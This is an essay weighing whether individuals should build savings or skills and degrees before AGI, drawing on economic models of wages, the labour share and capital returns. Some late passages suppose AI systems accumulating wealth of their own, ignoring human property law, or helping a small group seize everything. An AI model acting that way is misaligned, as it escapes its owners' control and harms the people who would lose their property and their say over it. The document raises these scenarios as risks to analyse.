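# Should individuals build savings rather than skills and degrees before AGI?

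## The essay behind the debate and the choice it poses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the work people now do for pay. Some writers use "transformative AI" to mean roughly the same thing. If companies build it, employers may stop needing people, and wages may disappear while shares, land and machines keep earning money for their owners. Since late 2024, writers on LessWrong and the EA Forum (online forums about AI risk and how to do good) and on related blogs have debated what individuals should do about this, especially whether to put saving ahead of education and a career.

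Economists would describe this as a choice between human capital and financial capital. Human capital is the skills, knowledge and credentials that raise what a person can earn by working. Financial capital is savings and claims on assets, such as shares, bonds and property. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets. The worry is that AGI will push the labour share, and with it the value of human capital, towards zero.

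As an illustration, a 22-year-old who has just finished a first degree could do a two-year master's, which would cost her $40,000 in fees and living costs, or take a job that lets her save $10,000 a year. After two years, the job would leave her $60,000 ahead. If the master's then adds $12,000 a year to her take-home pay, she catches up after five years of work, leaving interest aside, and comes out ahead for the rest of her career. This is why further study has so often been a good investment. But if paid work disappears three years after she graduates, she will have recovered only $36,000 of the $60,000, and she will have $24,000 less than if she had taken the job, with no wages to make up the difference. Her decision depends on how many years of pay she has left and on what her savings will buy after that.

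Informed people disagree about how long that is. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on the same day in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast the effects appear. They add that AI still does far better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones.

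### How the argument runs

The debate goes back to a blog post of 28 December 2024, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. In it, L Rudolf L (2024) disputes a claim he had often heard, that money won't matter once AGI exists. He asks readers to assume labour-replacing AI, meaning AI that does most paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people, so that human work has almost no market value. People who accept this assumption tend to reassure themselves that the state will pay everyone a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment, or that superintelligent AI will make everything plentiful. He argues that neither would do away with money, because many parties trading with each other need prices, and even enormous plenty is finite, so somebody has to allocate it. He allows one exception, a single AI that plans the whole economy.

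He then argues that money is bad at buying talent today. Jeff Bezos started the rocket company Blue Origin in 2000, two years before SpaceX. Blue Origin had much more funding for most of its history and employs nearly as many people (11,000 against 13,000), yet SpaceX has beaten it soundly. A century earlier, the Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to fly. L Rudolf L's explanation is that hiring is hard. Rich people without talent in a field are poor judges of it, very able people are scarce, and many of them care more about their work than about the pay. He also gives a counterexample, saying that quantitative trading firms have largely succeeded in buying up Britain's best science and engineering graduates. These hand-picked cases make it plausible that money often fails to buy the best people, but they don't establish how often.

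With AI the difficulty mostly goes away, because software can be copied. A brilliant human researcher works for one employer at a time, but anyone who can pay for the chips can run a copy of a brilliant AI researcher. Competition between copies pushes the price down. The AI also has no artistic vision or calling that conflicts with what the buyer wants, at least within the bounds of its safety training. He concedes that buyers may struggle to tell which AI is best. But they no longer have to sift through thousands of different, unproven people, so a given sum of money will achieve far more.

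Meanwhile most people lose their only bargaining power, which is that the state needs their work. A strike or a mutiny worries a government today because it cannot run the economy or the army without people. Citizens can also promise that money spent on their schools will make the country stronger in ten years. L Rudolf L thinks this self-interest, together with Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth, explains why states have come to treat their citizens better over the past few centuries. AI will add to the wealth, and its effect on the ideas is hard to predict, but it will remove the self-interest. Even feudal lords needed their peasants, whereas a state with labour-replacing AI would have little use for its population, and rivalry with other states would tempt it to spend on AI rather than on its people. He sees democracy as the best protection, but by his figures only about 13% of the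 world's people live in a liberal democracy.

He argues that nearly all the usual ways to rise from nothing are becoming harder. An investment fund might finance hundreds of AI-run start-ups directly, without needing human founders. Opportunities in science disappear early, because AI improves fastest where success is easy to score. Politics may remain the most accessible route, because voters will probably want a human in the job and because politicians write the rules. To judge whether governments would reduce inequality by choice, he relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history which concludes that large reductions have come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse and pandemics, and practically never from deliberate policy. If all this holds, people who own a great deal when labour-replacing AI arrives will stay ahead permanently, and their children will inherit that advantage.

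Scott Alexander gave a shorter explanation of the mechanism in a reply on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return. If one person starts with $10,000 and another with $1 million, and both fortunes grow a thousandfold, they end up with $10 million and $1 billion. The second person is still a hundred times richer, and the first has no wage to help narrow the gap.

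That example also shows why the argument is an awkward guide for a small saver, since the poorest person in it has $10 million. L Rudolf L is not mainly afraid of poverty, and he calculates how little generosity it might take to end it. If America's billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, their wealth would have to double 16 times, or grow roughly 70,000-fold, before that 1% could give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. This would take four years in an economy that doubled every three months. But he adds that slower growth, or a transition that strips most people of power, could put even material comfort in doubt.

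In the rich and stable future he describes, savings mostly buy rank and influence, and the $20,000 that a 22-year-old might save in two years would buy very little of either. He says that people without a lot of capital will have no chance of affecting the wider world, and adds "and maybe not even then" about those who have it. Her savings would matter much more if wages collapsed and the state paid out little or nothing. He treats that as a real possibility, but it isn't the main subject of his essay.

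### What he meant by capital, and what he advised

Part of the confusion comes from the word "capital", which L Rudolf L uses for factories, data centres and software as well as for the money that can pay for them. He says "money" when he means only the latter. By his title he therefore means that power will rest on machines and their owners, and no longer on the work of ordinary people. Readers who take "capital" to mean savings will read the title as financial advice. He later added a note at the top of the post to correct this reading and to say that he was mainly concerned with humanity's collective position and people's ability to change society, more than with inequality between individuals. A commenter on LessWrong wanted him to go further and state outright that he was not recommending saving money to spend after AGI. The commenter pointed out that some people who say "money won't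 matter" mean only that such saving is a bad strategy, not that everyone will be equal.

His advice to individuals takes up a few lines near the end. He writes that his argument raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years, and that readers should consider this. But he would be sad if anyone took a job in quantitative finance because of his essay. He would also be slightly sad if someone about to do something ambitious about AI instead joined the AI company Anthropic to collect money safely, while adding little beyond what the next candidate would have done. He sees the present as a rare time when the future order of the world is still open, and possibly the last great opportunity for human ambition, so he thinks people should use it. He gives no figure for how much to save and doesn't discuss whether a degree is worth taking.

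About a year later, he reviewed the post on LessWrong and said that people kept misunderstanding it. Readers had mostly discussed whether saving is a good way for an individual to prepare, and how bad inequality between people would be. He found many of those points good but tangential, because his main concerns were power, ambition and social change. He thought institutions that no longer need people have less reason to treat them well. He saw ambition as the main way people without money have changed the world, and he thought social change often happens because someone from below challenges whoever is on top. He considered the post's other title, *Capital, AGI, and human ambition*, clearer and thought it might have kept readers from focusing on personal wealth. He also agreed with his critics that nobody should waste such a consequential period just accumulating money.

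The man whose essay prompted the case for saving first doesn't recommend it himself, because he thinks hoarding money is a poor use of an important moment. The 22-year-old could agree with him and still want to know whether her savings would protect her if wages stopped.

### The comparison with oil states

In April 2025 he returned to the subject with a co-author, this time writing as Rudolf Laine. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) includes a reworked version of the earlier essay as one chapter. It omits the passage on personal finance and adds a comparison with countries that live off oil or minerals.

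Most governments get their revenue by taxing people and businesses, so they gain when their citizens become more productive. Schools, roads and reliable courts pay for themselves. A government that lives off oil gains much less from these things and needs to spend only enough to extract and export the oil. As a result, countries rich in resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has over $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect, with governments and companies drawing their income from AI systems and losing their reason to invest in people. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out, which gives governments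 some reason to develop other industries. They suggest watching how much government revenue depends on AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Dependence on AI companies anywhere near the Saudi level would be a sign that the resource curse is taking hold.

Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that countries with similar resource income can treat their citizens very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists whom Drago and Laine quote attribute the difference to what rulers believe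 they must do to stay in power. Norway, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, did better still. Its national fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen, over five times the $60,000 at stake in the 22-year-old's choice. If the comparison is sound, her government could matter more to her than her savings. It could also determine whether she keeps them, since Drago and Laine count the courts that protect property among the things states provide because productive citizens pay for them.

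They expect large white-collar firms to begin by hiring fewer beginners, which saves money without firing anyone. As the AI improves, they expect entry-level hiring to stop and managers to use a recession or a bad quarter to start layoffs, which move up the organisation until only the top executives remain in some firms. Regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers could slow this down, and some industries rely on prestige and personal contact that are hard to automate. This order matters to a new graduate because the job that would let her save is a beginner's job, and the master's would very often lead to one too.

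Drago and Laine never tell people to save. They advise the young to "get ambitious", because they think the traditional prestigious careers are closing anyway, and to start companies whose technology keeps people economically useful. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025), Drago also advises taking career risks during the transition. Both still see value in skills. They describe a race between people who retrain and AI companies that keep filling the gaps in what their systems can do, and they want people to learn to oversee AI and to use judgement, taste and local knowledge. They have less faith in current schooling, which in their view concentrates on short, easily graded tasks and so teaches exactly what AI automates. By that standard, a master's with long, messy projects would be better than one that consists mainly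 of such tasks.

All of this depends on people having time to use the skills. Drago and Laine thought people working with AI would keep an edge for at least a few years. They pointed to the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. If the trend continued at its pace at the time, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in almost seven years, though they expected breakthroughs to shorten the wait. The forecast Lifland and colleagues published nineteen months later leaves much less time.

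## How long skills and degrees will keep paying

In many of the models economists have built of AI taking over more work, wages rise for a while before they fall, so people can't reliably judge from good pay today how long it will last.

### Wages as machines take over tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a threshold that rises each year. The tasks depend on each other, so a firm can't make up for a missing task by doing more of another. When machines take over some tasks, output grows and the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck, which pushes wages up. But the displaced workers crowd into those remaining tasks, which pushes wages down. Investment in more machines helps workers because it makes the work that only people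 can do more valuable. The paper describes the outcome as a race between automation and capital accumulation.

Once machines can do every task, no amount of investment can keep wages up, because a worker earns only what the machine that could replace her earns. Wages can also collapse well before that, as in a scenario where full automation takes five years and they collapse after about three. If AI takes over a large share of work quickly but leaves many hard tasks to people, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. Wages can rise forever if automation is slow enough and there are always enough tasks that only people can do.

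Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion. He assumes that AGI can do any job if it gets enough computing power, or "compute". A wage then settles at the value of the compute needed to replace the worker in her most demanding task. Wages stay above zero because hiring her frees that compute for something else. But compute keeps growing and the workforce doesn't, so the labour share tends to zero. It can be no higher than

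human compute / (total compute + human compute)

where human compute is the computing power it would take to replicate everybody's work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. Eight billion people at 10^16 make 8 × 10^25. If the world's computers could perform 10^28, labour would get at most about 0.8% of national income. That total is ten million times his figure for today's computers, and with 10^18 operations per brain the limit would be about 44%. The date at which labour's share becomes tiny is therefore very uncertain, but in his model it arrives eventually if compute keeps growing.

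Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it. Otherwise, some of them could move to a zone without AI, work as they used to and produce more. This is consistent with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh because the two papers measure from different starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computers, while Korinek and Suh begin with machines already doing about 61% of tasks. Their starting values give a wage of 1.4 units, which drops by nearly two-thirds to 0.5 after full automation. Their formula gives the same 0.5 for an economy with no automation, so workers lose the extra pay they get today for doing what machines can't.

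Today's economy is the right starting point for someone choosing a degree now. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make a similar point in *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's paper. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" when it is measured from today's partial automation, and add that scarce materials such as rare earth minerals could limit growth. Restrepo accepts that his proof fails if people and AI compete for such resources, though he thinks AI would also help to expand the supply. He also expects that if automation depends on better algorithms, the wage for a skill will drop suddenly, on the day AI masters the last task that needs it. If the shortage is of compute, he expects the change to be gradual.

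Korinek and Suh also consider people with different skills. When machines pass a worker's skill level, her human capital is "fully devalued", and people with more human capital lose more. Workers still ahead of the machines can meanwhile earn more than ever. A degree might keep someone ahead for longer, but only if it teaches skills that are hard for machines, which aren't always the ones people find hard. For example, walking over uneven ground takes far more computing than arithmetic does.

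In *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI and the economy, future wages depend heavily on whether a few tasks always need a person. Under the default settings, wages rise about tenfold by 2037 and then plunge, according to *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025) by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. If 1% of tasks always need a person, wages keep rising indefinitely because everybody ends up doing those tasks. Society could choose to reserve such tasks for people, and Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges as examples.

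The tenfold figure deserves little trust. Epoch AI says in its documentation that *GATE*'s outputs aren't its forecasts and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern. Under the default settings, workers also move freely from automated tasks to the remaining ones. A real accountant may be unable to do the remaining work, and could lose her income while average wages rise sharply.

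A falling labour share doesn't by itself mean lower pay. The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so 60% of $100,000 is less than 50% of $150,000. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the decline in America's labour share accounted for about 16% of the growth in real wages between 1954 and 2019. They find that a further decline would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. They warn that inequality would grow and that some sectors could lose, and the result doesn't hold where the share falls because firms have gained market power. For any given amount of capital per worker, there is also a labour share that maximises wages, and declines below it reduce them. Their evidence is a good reason not to panic about the next few percentage points of decline, but it comes from economies that still needed nearly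 everybody's work.

The average also hides a difference that matters a lot to graduates, between cognitive jobs (management, professional, sales and office work) and all others. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, separates the two groups. It compares 2030 under three AI scenarios with a path without AI, and assigns no probabilities to the scenarios.

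| Scenario for 2030 | Cognitive wages | Other wages | Labour share | Unemployment among cognitive workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +0.4% | +1.1% | 59.4% | 2.9% |
| Substantial | −0.3% | +5.9% | 56.1% | 4.5% |
| Extreme | −11.5% | +33.6% | 45.2% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, pay for cognitive work falls by about a third relative to pay for other work. A degree whose main benefit is entry to an office job would lose much of its advantage, even though the average wage would be 9.7% higher than without AI. The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten those other jobs too.

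### Which skills to learn in the meantime

Todd argues in the June 2025 article that if wages rise before they fall, it makes sense to have the right skills during the rise. His example is the cash machine, which reached American banks in large numbers in the 1990s. The number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened many more of them. Total teller employment grew for two decades, as tellers switched from counting cash to serving customers. Then online banking automated much more of the job, and employment fell.

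Todd looks for skills that are hard for AI, that become more useful as AI improves, that produce things people would buy much more of, and that other people can't pick up quickly. He ends up recommending these:

- using AI to solve real problems
- personal effectiveness, such as working productively, getting on with people and learning fast
- leadership, including management, strategy and real expertise in a field
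- communication and taste
- getting things done in government
- complex physical skills, such as those of a data-centre electrician

He is less sure about routine office work, coding, applied maths and making images. The jobs most exposed to AI pay roughly $100,000–200,000 a year in America, so they include many that people get degrees for. He suggests that spending a month or two learning to code may have become more valuable, and spending years on it less valuable.

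Some of his evidence is out of date. In 2025 he wrote that AI could manage software tasks of only about an hour and lost track on longer ones. It now often finishes tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also thought AI was weak at new conceptual insights and at messy projects lasting years, such as building a company. But he acknowledged then that AI might surpass most people at such projects relatively soon and might produce new ideas by brute force. It is therefore risky for a student to choose a course because AI is bad at something today.

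Todd updated his advice in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded for 80,000 Hours in May 2026. He sets out three scenarios: AGI by 2029, a slower arrival, and a plateau that lasts for decades. He doesn't think everybody should plan for the earliest date. His reasoning is about doing good as well as earning money. A new graduate has far less influence today than a senior official, so she has more to gain from preparing for the later scenarios.

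Todd's list of skills has hardly changed, though he puts more weight on "relational jobs", where customers want a human being. He now uses radiologists as his example of partial automation. Their numbers have risen and they earn around $500,000 a year in America, even though people have long expected AI to replace them. He says this is because they spend only about a third of their time analysing images. He also advises students who could do white-collar work against retraining as plumbers, because the pay gap is still large and it may be a long time before plumbers out-earn white-collar workers. He suggests they look instead for white-collar jobs with more management, social contact or messy problems. He thinks the case for a trade is stronger than it used to be for someone who was already undecided between a trade and college.

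This advice works best if automation comes in stages, leaving people time to move from one task to the next. That might happen because, as Thompson and colleagues point out, a machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. They cite a computer vision study which found that employing people would remain cheaper for decades in many tasks, even if the cost of automation halved every year. General-purpose AI weakens that argument, since the cost of developing one system can be spread over thousands of different tasks.

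### What has happened to graduates so far

Forecasts of AI's effects on jobs go further than the current evidence. Anthropic cites research showing that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fits Drago and Laine's expectation that firms would start by hiring fewer beginners. However, Korinek and colleagues describe the overall effects on the labour market as "relatively muted" so far, and they say the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations is mixed. They think this could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun.

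Computer science enrolment at American universities fell in 2026, and students may already be reacting to AI. Enrolment reflects what students expect, and those expectations may come from headlines about AI as much as from real job offers. If enough students avoid the subject, those who do graduate could find it easier to get work. Weak entry-level hiring may also have causes other than AI, because many of the jobs exposed to AI are in technology firms, which hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare similar employers that differ mainly in how much they use AI.

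Over the longer run, technology has raised the rewards for skill. Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race*, estimates that for a person with an IQ of 115, one more IQ point was worth about $4,500 a year in 1975 and $16,600 in 2024, adjusted for inflation. He infers this from the spread of household incomes and uses IQ as a stand-in for skill, so the figures are rough. He argues that such rewards push people to spend more on education than is good for them collectively. His estimates cover a period when machines couldn't do most skilled work, so we can't tell from them what a degree will earn in the 2030s.

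### Starting a degree and finishing one

Todd argues that long training has become less attractive because AI is changing work quickly and unpredictably, though a year or two of training can still be sensible. He thinks graduate study can be worthwhile for people who expect slow progress in AI, can do useful work while they study, or lack better options. True expertise may also become more valuable, but the standard keeps rising, so he recommends pursuing it only to people who can reach the front of their field quickly and stay there. A five-year PhD started now would end in late 2031, about four years after Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that institutions adapt slowly, the same PhD could still lead to a career.

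He is more cautious about dropping out of college, because he thinks finishing still makes most people much more employable and is worth it for them. The case for dropping out is stronger than it was, especially at universities that forbid AI tools, but he usually advises against it unless the student has an offer of paid work. Students can use summer projects to get such an offer sooner, or try to graduate early.

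Starting a degree and finishing one are very different decisions, as an example shows. Suppose a two-year degree costs $140,000 in fees and lost pay, and adds $15,000 a year to earnings for 40 years. If the extra pay lasts all 40 years, it totals $600,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance each year that it ends permanently, because AI has made the skill worthless or ended paid work altogether. The chance of getting the first payment is 0.9, the chance of getting the second is 0.9 × 0.9, and so on. The expected total is $15,000 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁴⁰), or about $133,000. The last column of the table is for a student with one year left, whose remaining cost is $70,000.

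| Chance each year that the extra pay ends | Expected extra pay | Result of starting | Result of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $600,000 | +$460,000 | +$530,000 |
| 10% | $133,000 | −$7,000 | +$63,000 |
| 20% | $60,000 | −$80,000 | −$10,000 |

Starting breaks even at a risk of about 9.5% a year. The 22-year-old would do better with the cheaper master's, which would leave her $60,000 behind and add $12,000 a year to her pay. Over 40 years, she could expect about $106,000 of extra pay at a 10% risk and $48,000 at a 20% risk. At a 10% risk, there is an even chance that the extra pay ends within about seven years. At 20%, that falls to just over three years. Someone who accepts Lifland and colleagues' forecast and expects wages to follow the technology quickly would have to assume a risk above 20%.

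The example leaves out what she could earn by investing the money instead. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, 40 certain payments of $15,000 are worth about $257,000 today. With a 10% yearly risk that the skill loses its value, they are worth about $90,000. AI could raise the return on investments, as it does in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, and that would further weaken the case for the degree. The example also assumes the risk starts at graduation. If the skill could lose its value while she is still studying, the expected $133,000 falls to about $108,000.

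The calculation also assumes that the extra pay stays at $15,000 until it ends. In the models above, it might rise first, which would favour the degree if she graduated in time to benefit. But if wages in general are about to peak, she could be giving up two of the best-paid years of her life to study. The calculation leaves out enjoyment of the subject, friendships and a better understanding of the world, which are benefits she would keep if paid work disappeared.

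## Whether savings will keep their value after AGI

Savings can replace a lost wage only if their owner still has them and still needs to buy things. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) makes the economic case that savings will hold their value and probably grow enormously. Philip Trammell is an economist at Epoch AI, and Dwarkesh Patel interviews AI researchers on his podcast. They start from economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless something like a war interrupts it. They think this claim was wrong about the past but will probably be true of an economy in which machines do the work.

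### Why owners could end up with nearly all income

Until now, accumulating capital has lowered the return on it. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so each extra hammer earns its owner less than the one before. Employers with plenty of equipment also compete for people to use it, so accumulation by the rich has tended to push wages up.

Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily machines can stand in for workers. In the standard model,

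capital income / labour income = c × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where c is a constant. Suppose owners of capital receive 30% of all income, which is within the historical range of 20–40%. If σ is 0.5, doubling the capital per worker cuts their share to about 18%. If σ is 2, the same doubling raises it to about 38%, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 81%.

Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines have been poor substitutes for workers, at least in America. The capital share didn't shrink to nothing, because inventors kept finding ways for each worker to do more with more equipment. But if robots and AI can do whatever a worker does, new machines no longer need people to run them. Owners can then keep reinvesting without driving down their returns, and the capital share approaches 1. The capital share also approaches 1 in Restrepo's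 model, which counts computing power instead of machines in general.

If some important work always needs people, the result does not hold, and labour's share of income could even rise. Wages in *GATE* keep rising under the same condition.

### Who owns the capital that would gain

A typical family's biggest asset is its home, and Trammell and Patel think almost no asset is as badly placed to benefit from AGI as an ordinary house. It plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and very rich people won't bid for it as they might for a beautiful beach. Little of its price is for the land itself. The median American house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The buyer is mostly paying for an ageing building or for being near other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. But an owner who has paid off her house still doesn't have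 to pay rent, which helps a lot if she has no wages.

They expect shares to do better. They predict that a fund holding the whole stock market would pay higher dividends, though they accept that its price might fall. Few people would get much of that income. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the poorest half own 1%. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares.

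The largest gains may go to investors in young private companies, which most people can't buy into. Private firms' share of American corporate capital had risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% when Trammell and Patel wrote. One reason is that outsiders find it hard to value secret technology, so small investors offer less for it than large ones who can investigate. Small investors can still own part of some private companies indirectly, since listed companies such as Microsoft hold stakes in private ones such as OpenAI. But a person with $20,000 in an index fund should expect their savings to grow more slowly than those of a billionaire who can also invest in private companies directly.

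Today, people who spend their savings can rebuild them by working, but Trammell and Patel think that once wages are gone, a family that spends all its capital would find it essentially impossible to recover.

### How people could lose what they own

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, accepts the arithmetic but disputes its unstated assumptions. He lists them in *Dos Capital* (Mowshowitz, 2026): people will continue to own most of the capital, they will make sensible decisions about it in a world that has advanced beyond their abilities, and everybody will respect their property indefinitely.

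In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes the assumption about ownership. He expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero, because rapid change creates new kinds of capital and AIs will know more about them than people do. The usual comparison is with landed aristocrats, who owned most capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution. Within a century or two, factory owners who had started with far less had overtaken them, so ownership wasn't enough for the aristocrats to keep their position.

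The landowners faced several disadvantages that human investors could face too. Wealth moved into factories and railways, which were hard to judge for people who knew farmland. New firms often grew from a small loan by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy into them. Even today, index funds hold mainly established companies, and no fund can hold every start-up. The people running a business also know far more about it than its shareholders, who may have little say in its decisions. If AIs founded and ran the new firms and could hold property, they could build up wealth of their own.

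If the original owners lose 1% of their share each time the economy doubles, they will have half of it left after 69 doublings. If they lose 50% each time, they will have less than 1% of it left after seven. Their wealth in dollars still grows 1.98 times per doubling in the first case and stays constant in the second. Humanity could therefore lose control of the economy while a small saver becomes much richer, just as many descendants of aristocrats live more comfortably than their ancestors did.

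One reply about control is that some old noble families are still very rich, but these few survivors are weak evidence about the landowners whose fortunes declined. A better reply is that industrialists had no loyalty to landowners, whereas people may be able to build AI that reliably works for its owner. Everyone's AI could then find the new investments for them, which would close the information gap. This depends on methods for aligning AI, which are still imperfect.

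A more radical objection is that property itself won't survive. Ownership means something because courts and police enforce it. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who complains of a "huge, bizarre, and unflagged presumption" that human property law will bind superintelligent AI. Even an AI that cared about human welfare might not respect the existing distribution of wealth, since it would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever people happened to own on a particular date.

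Scott Alexander doubts that last possibility in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Alexander, 2025). He argues that AI companies and governments will each want AI that obeys them, so neither has much reason to build one that follows its own moral judgement. If they succeed, the people giving the orders will mostly be those with money and positions under the present system, and they may well keep that system. The part about obedience seems plausible to me, but I'm less convinced that the present system would survive, because an obedient AI could also help a small group seize everything.

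If property does collapse, savings and degrees would both be worthless. That possibility is a reason to spend time and money on things that are worth having now, but not a reason to choose savings over a degree or a degree over savings.

Small owners could also lose their assets while the law stays formally in place. A company's main shareholders might have another firm they own buy it at a low price. A company might hire its largest investors and pay them big salaries instead of paying everyone dividends. Good fakes would make this harder to fight. Someone whose hacked computer showed her fake news of a crash, with fake experts explaining it, might sell at the wrong moment or never learn that she had a claim. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026), a LessWrong post, brings up a real precedent for small owners losing out legally. After the Soviet Union fell, ordinary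 Russians received shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies.

Current rules protect small shareholders by requiring companies to treat all holders of the same class of share alike, so a pensioner benefits when a large fund defends its own stake. Cheap AI could also give her legal help that only the rich can afford now. Both protections depend on working courts and information she can trust.

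A saver whose ownership is secure might still own the wrong assets. Once AI makes skilled work cheap, value should move to whatever is still scarce, such as chip factories, electricity and rare minerals. An ice-cream van is capital, but it would not be a bottleneck the way a mineral refinery would. This is more an argument against holding a narrow set of assets than against saving, because investors can buy shares in many of the companies that own chip factories and power stations.

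### Whether a little wealth would make much difference

Other critics expect property to survive but think most people needn't worry about accumulating it. Alexander's 2025 essay gives eight reasons to doubt that AGI would make today's inequality permanent. They range from human extinction to virtual worlds where anyone can live as the richest person. The one he calls "pretty likely" is that governments will tax the rich. Voters who tolerate large fortunes while the economy needs investors may be less tolerant once the rich are immortal and no longer work.

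He also imagines a UBI of $50,000 a year during a boom in which investments grow a thousandfold each year. Someone who invests half of it has $25 million a year later, while her less thrifty friends still have only their $50,000. In this scenario, a person with no savings when AGI arrives could soon become rich.

The example depends heavily on when the payments start. Suppose they begin a year into the boom. By the time the newcomer's first $25,000 has grown to $25 million, a person who had $20,000 invested from the beginning has $20 billion, or 800 times as much. Early savings would greatly affect people's relative wealth, but both people would have more than they could easily spend. Alexander made up the thousandfold return for the sake of argument, and he assumes that small investors can get it.

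In January 2026 he went further in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Alexander, 2026), a response to the popular Silicon Valley slogan that people have a few years left to get rich before they fall into a "permanent underclass". He thinks few futures lie between annihilation and plenty for all, and that people would be fine even in those. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged 10% of his wealth to charity, and Alexander argues that in a civilisation that owns galaxies, such giving might leave even the poorest people with a moon each. Like L Rudolf L, he thinks well-off people should spend these years trying to change the world rather than trying to get rich.

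After readers objected to the tone, he restated the argument more soberly in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grows a hundredfold and the stock market keeps pace, $25,000 in stocks becomes $2.5 million. People with no savings could keep today's standard of living if the rest of society gave them 1% of its wealth, because 1% of an economy a hundred times larger is as much as the whole economy now. After millionfold growth, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government.

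He does agree that savings are worth having for the transition. People in the first industries that AI takes over could have a very bad time before the growth arrives, and their money might run out first. But he thinks that turning a six-digit fortune into an eight-digit one before AGI would bring little benefit beyond pride.

### Whether anyone would pay people who have nothing

Alexander's reassurance depends on the rich, or the governments that tax them, continuing to share with people they don't need. *Aligned AI is dual use technology*, an earlier LessWrong post, argues that such generosity towards strangers is rare. The median American gives nothing to fight global poverty. People abroad still die of preventable diseases, though a French peasant in 1023 might have expected France to one day be rich enough to stop this. The rich can always find something else to buy, including, in the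 far future, a longer life.

A commenter there cites a Forbes count showing that the 400 richest Americans in 2023 had donated more than $250 billion, less than 6% of their combined net worth. The commenter takes this as evidence of selfishness, but it is well above the 1% that Alexander's argument requires. Who receives the money matters more than the amount, since a donor can give billions to universities and museums without feeding anyone. Some rich people may also enjoy having power over others, and people who depend entirely on gifts can't easily refuse a donor's conditions. These doubts strengthen the case for modest savings, because people with their own income don't have to rely on gifts.

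State support is more reliable than charity. L Rudolf L expects governments to lose interest in citizens whose work they don't need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, call such views perhaps "too fatalistic". Nearly every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value highly, including the disabled, the destitute and above all the elderly. Trammell and Ho describe how the rich could keep funding such payments. A wealthy person who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system funded by the others' taxes, and the others keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped.

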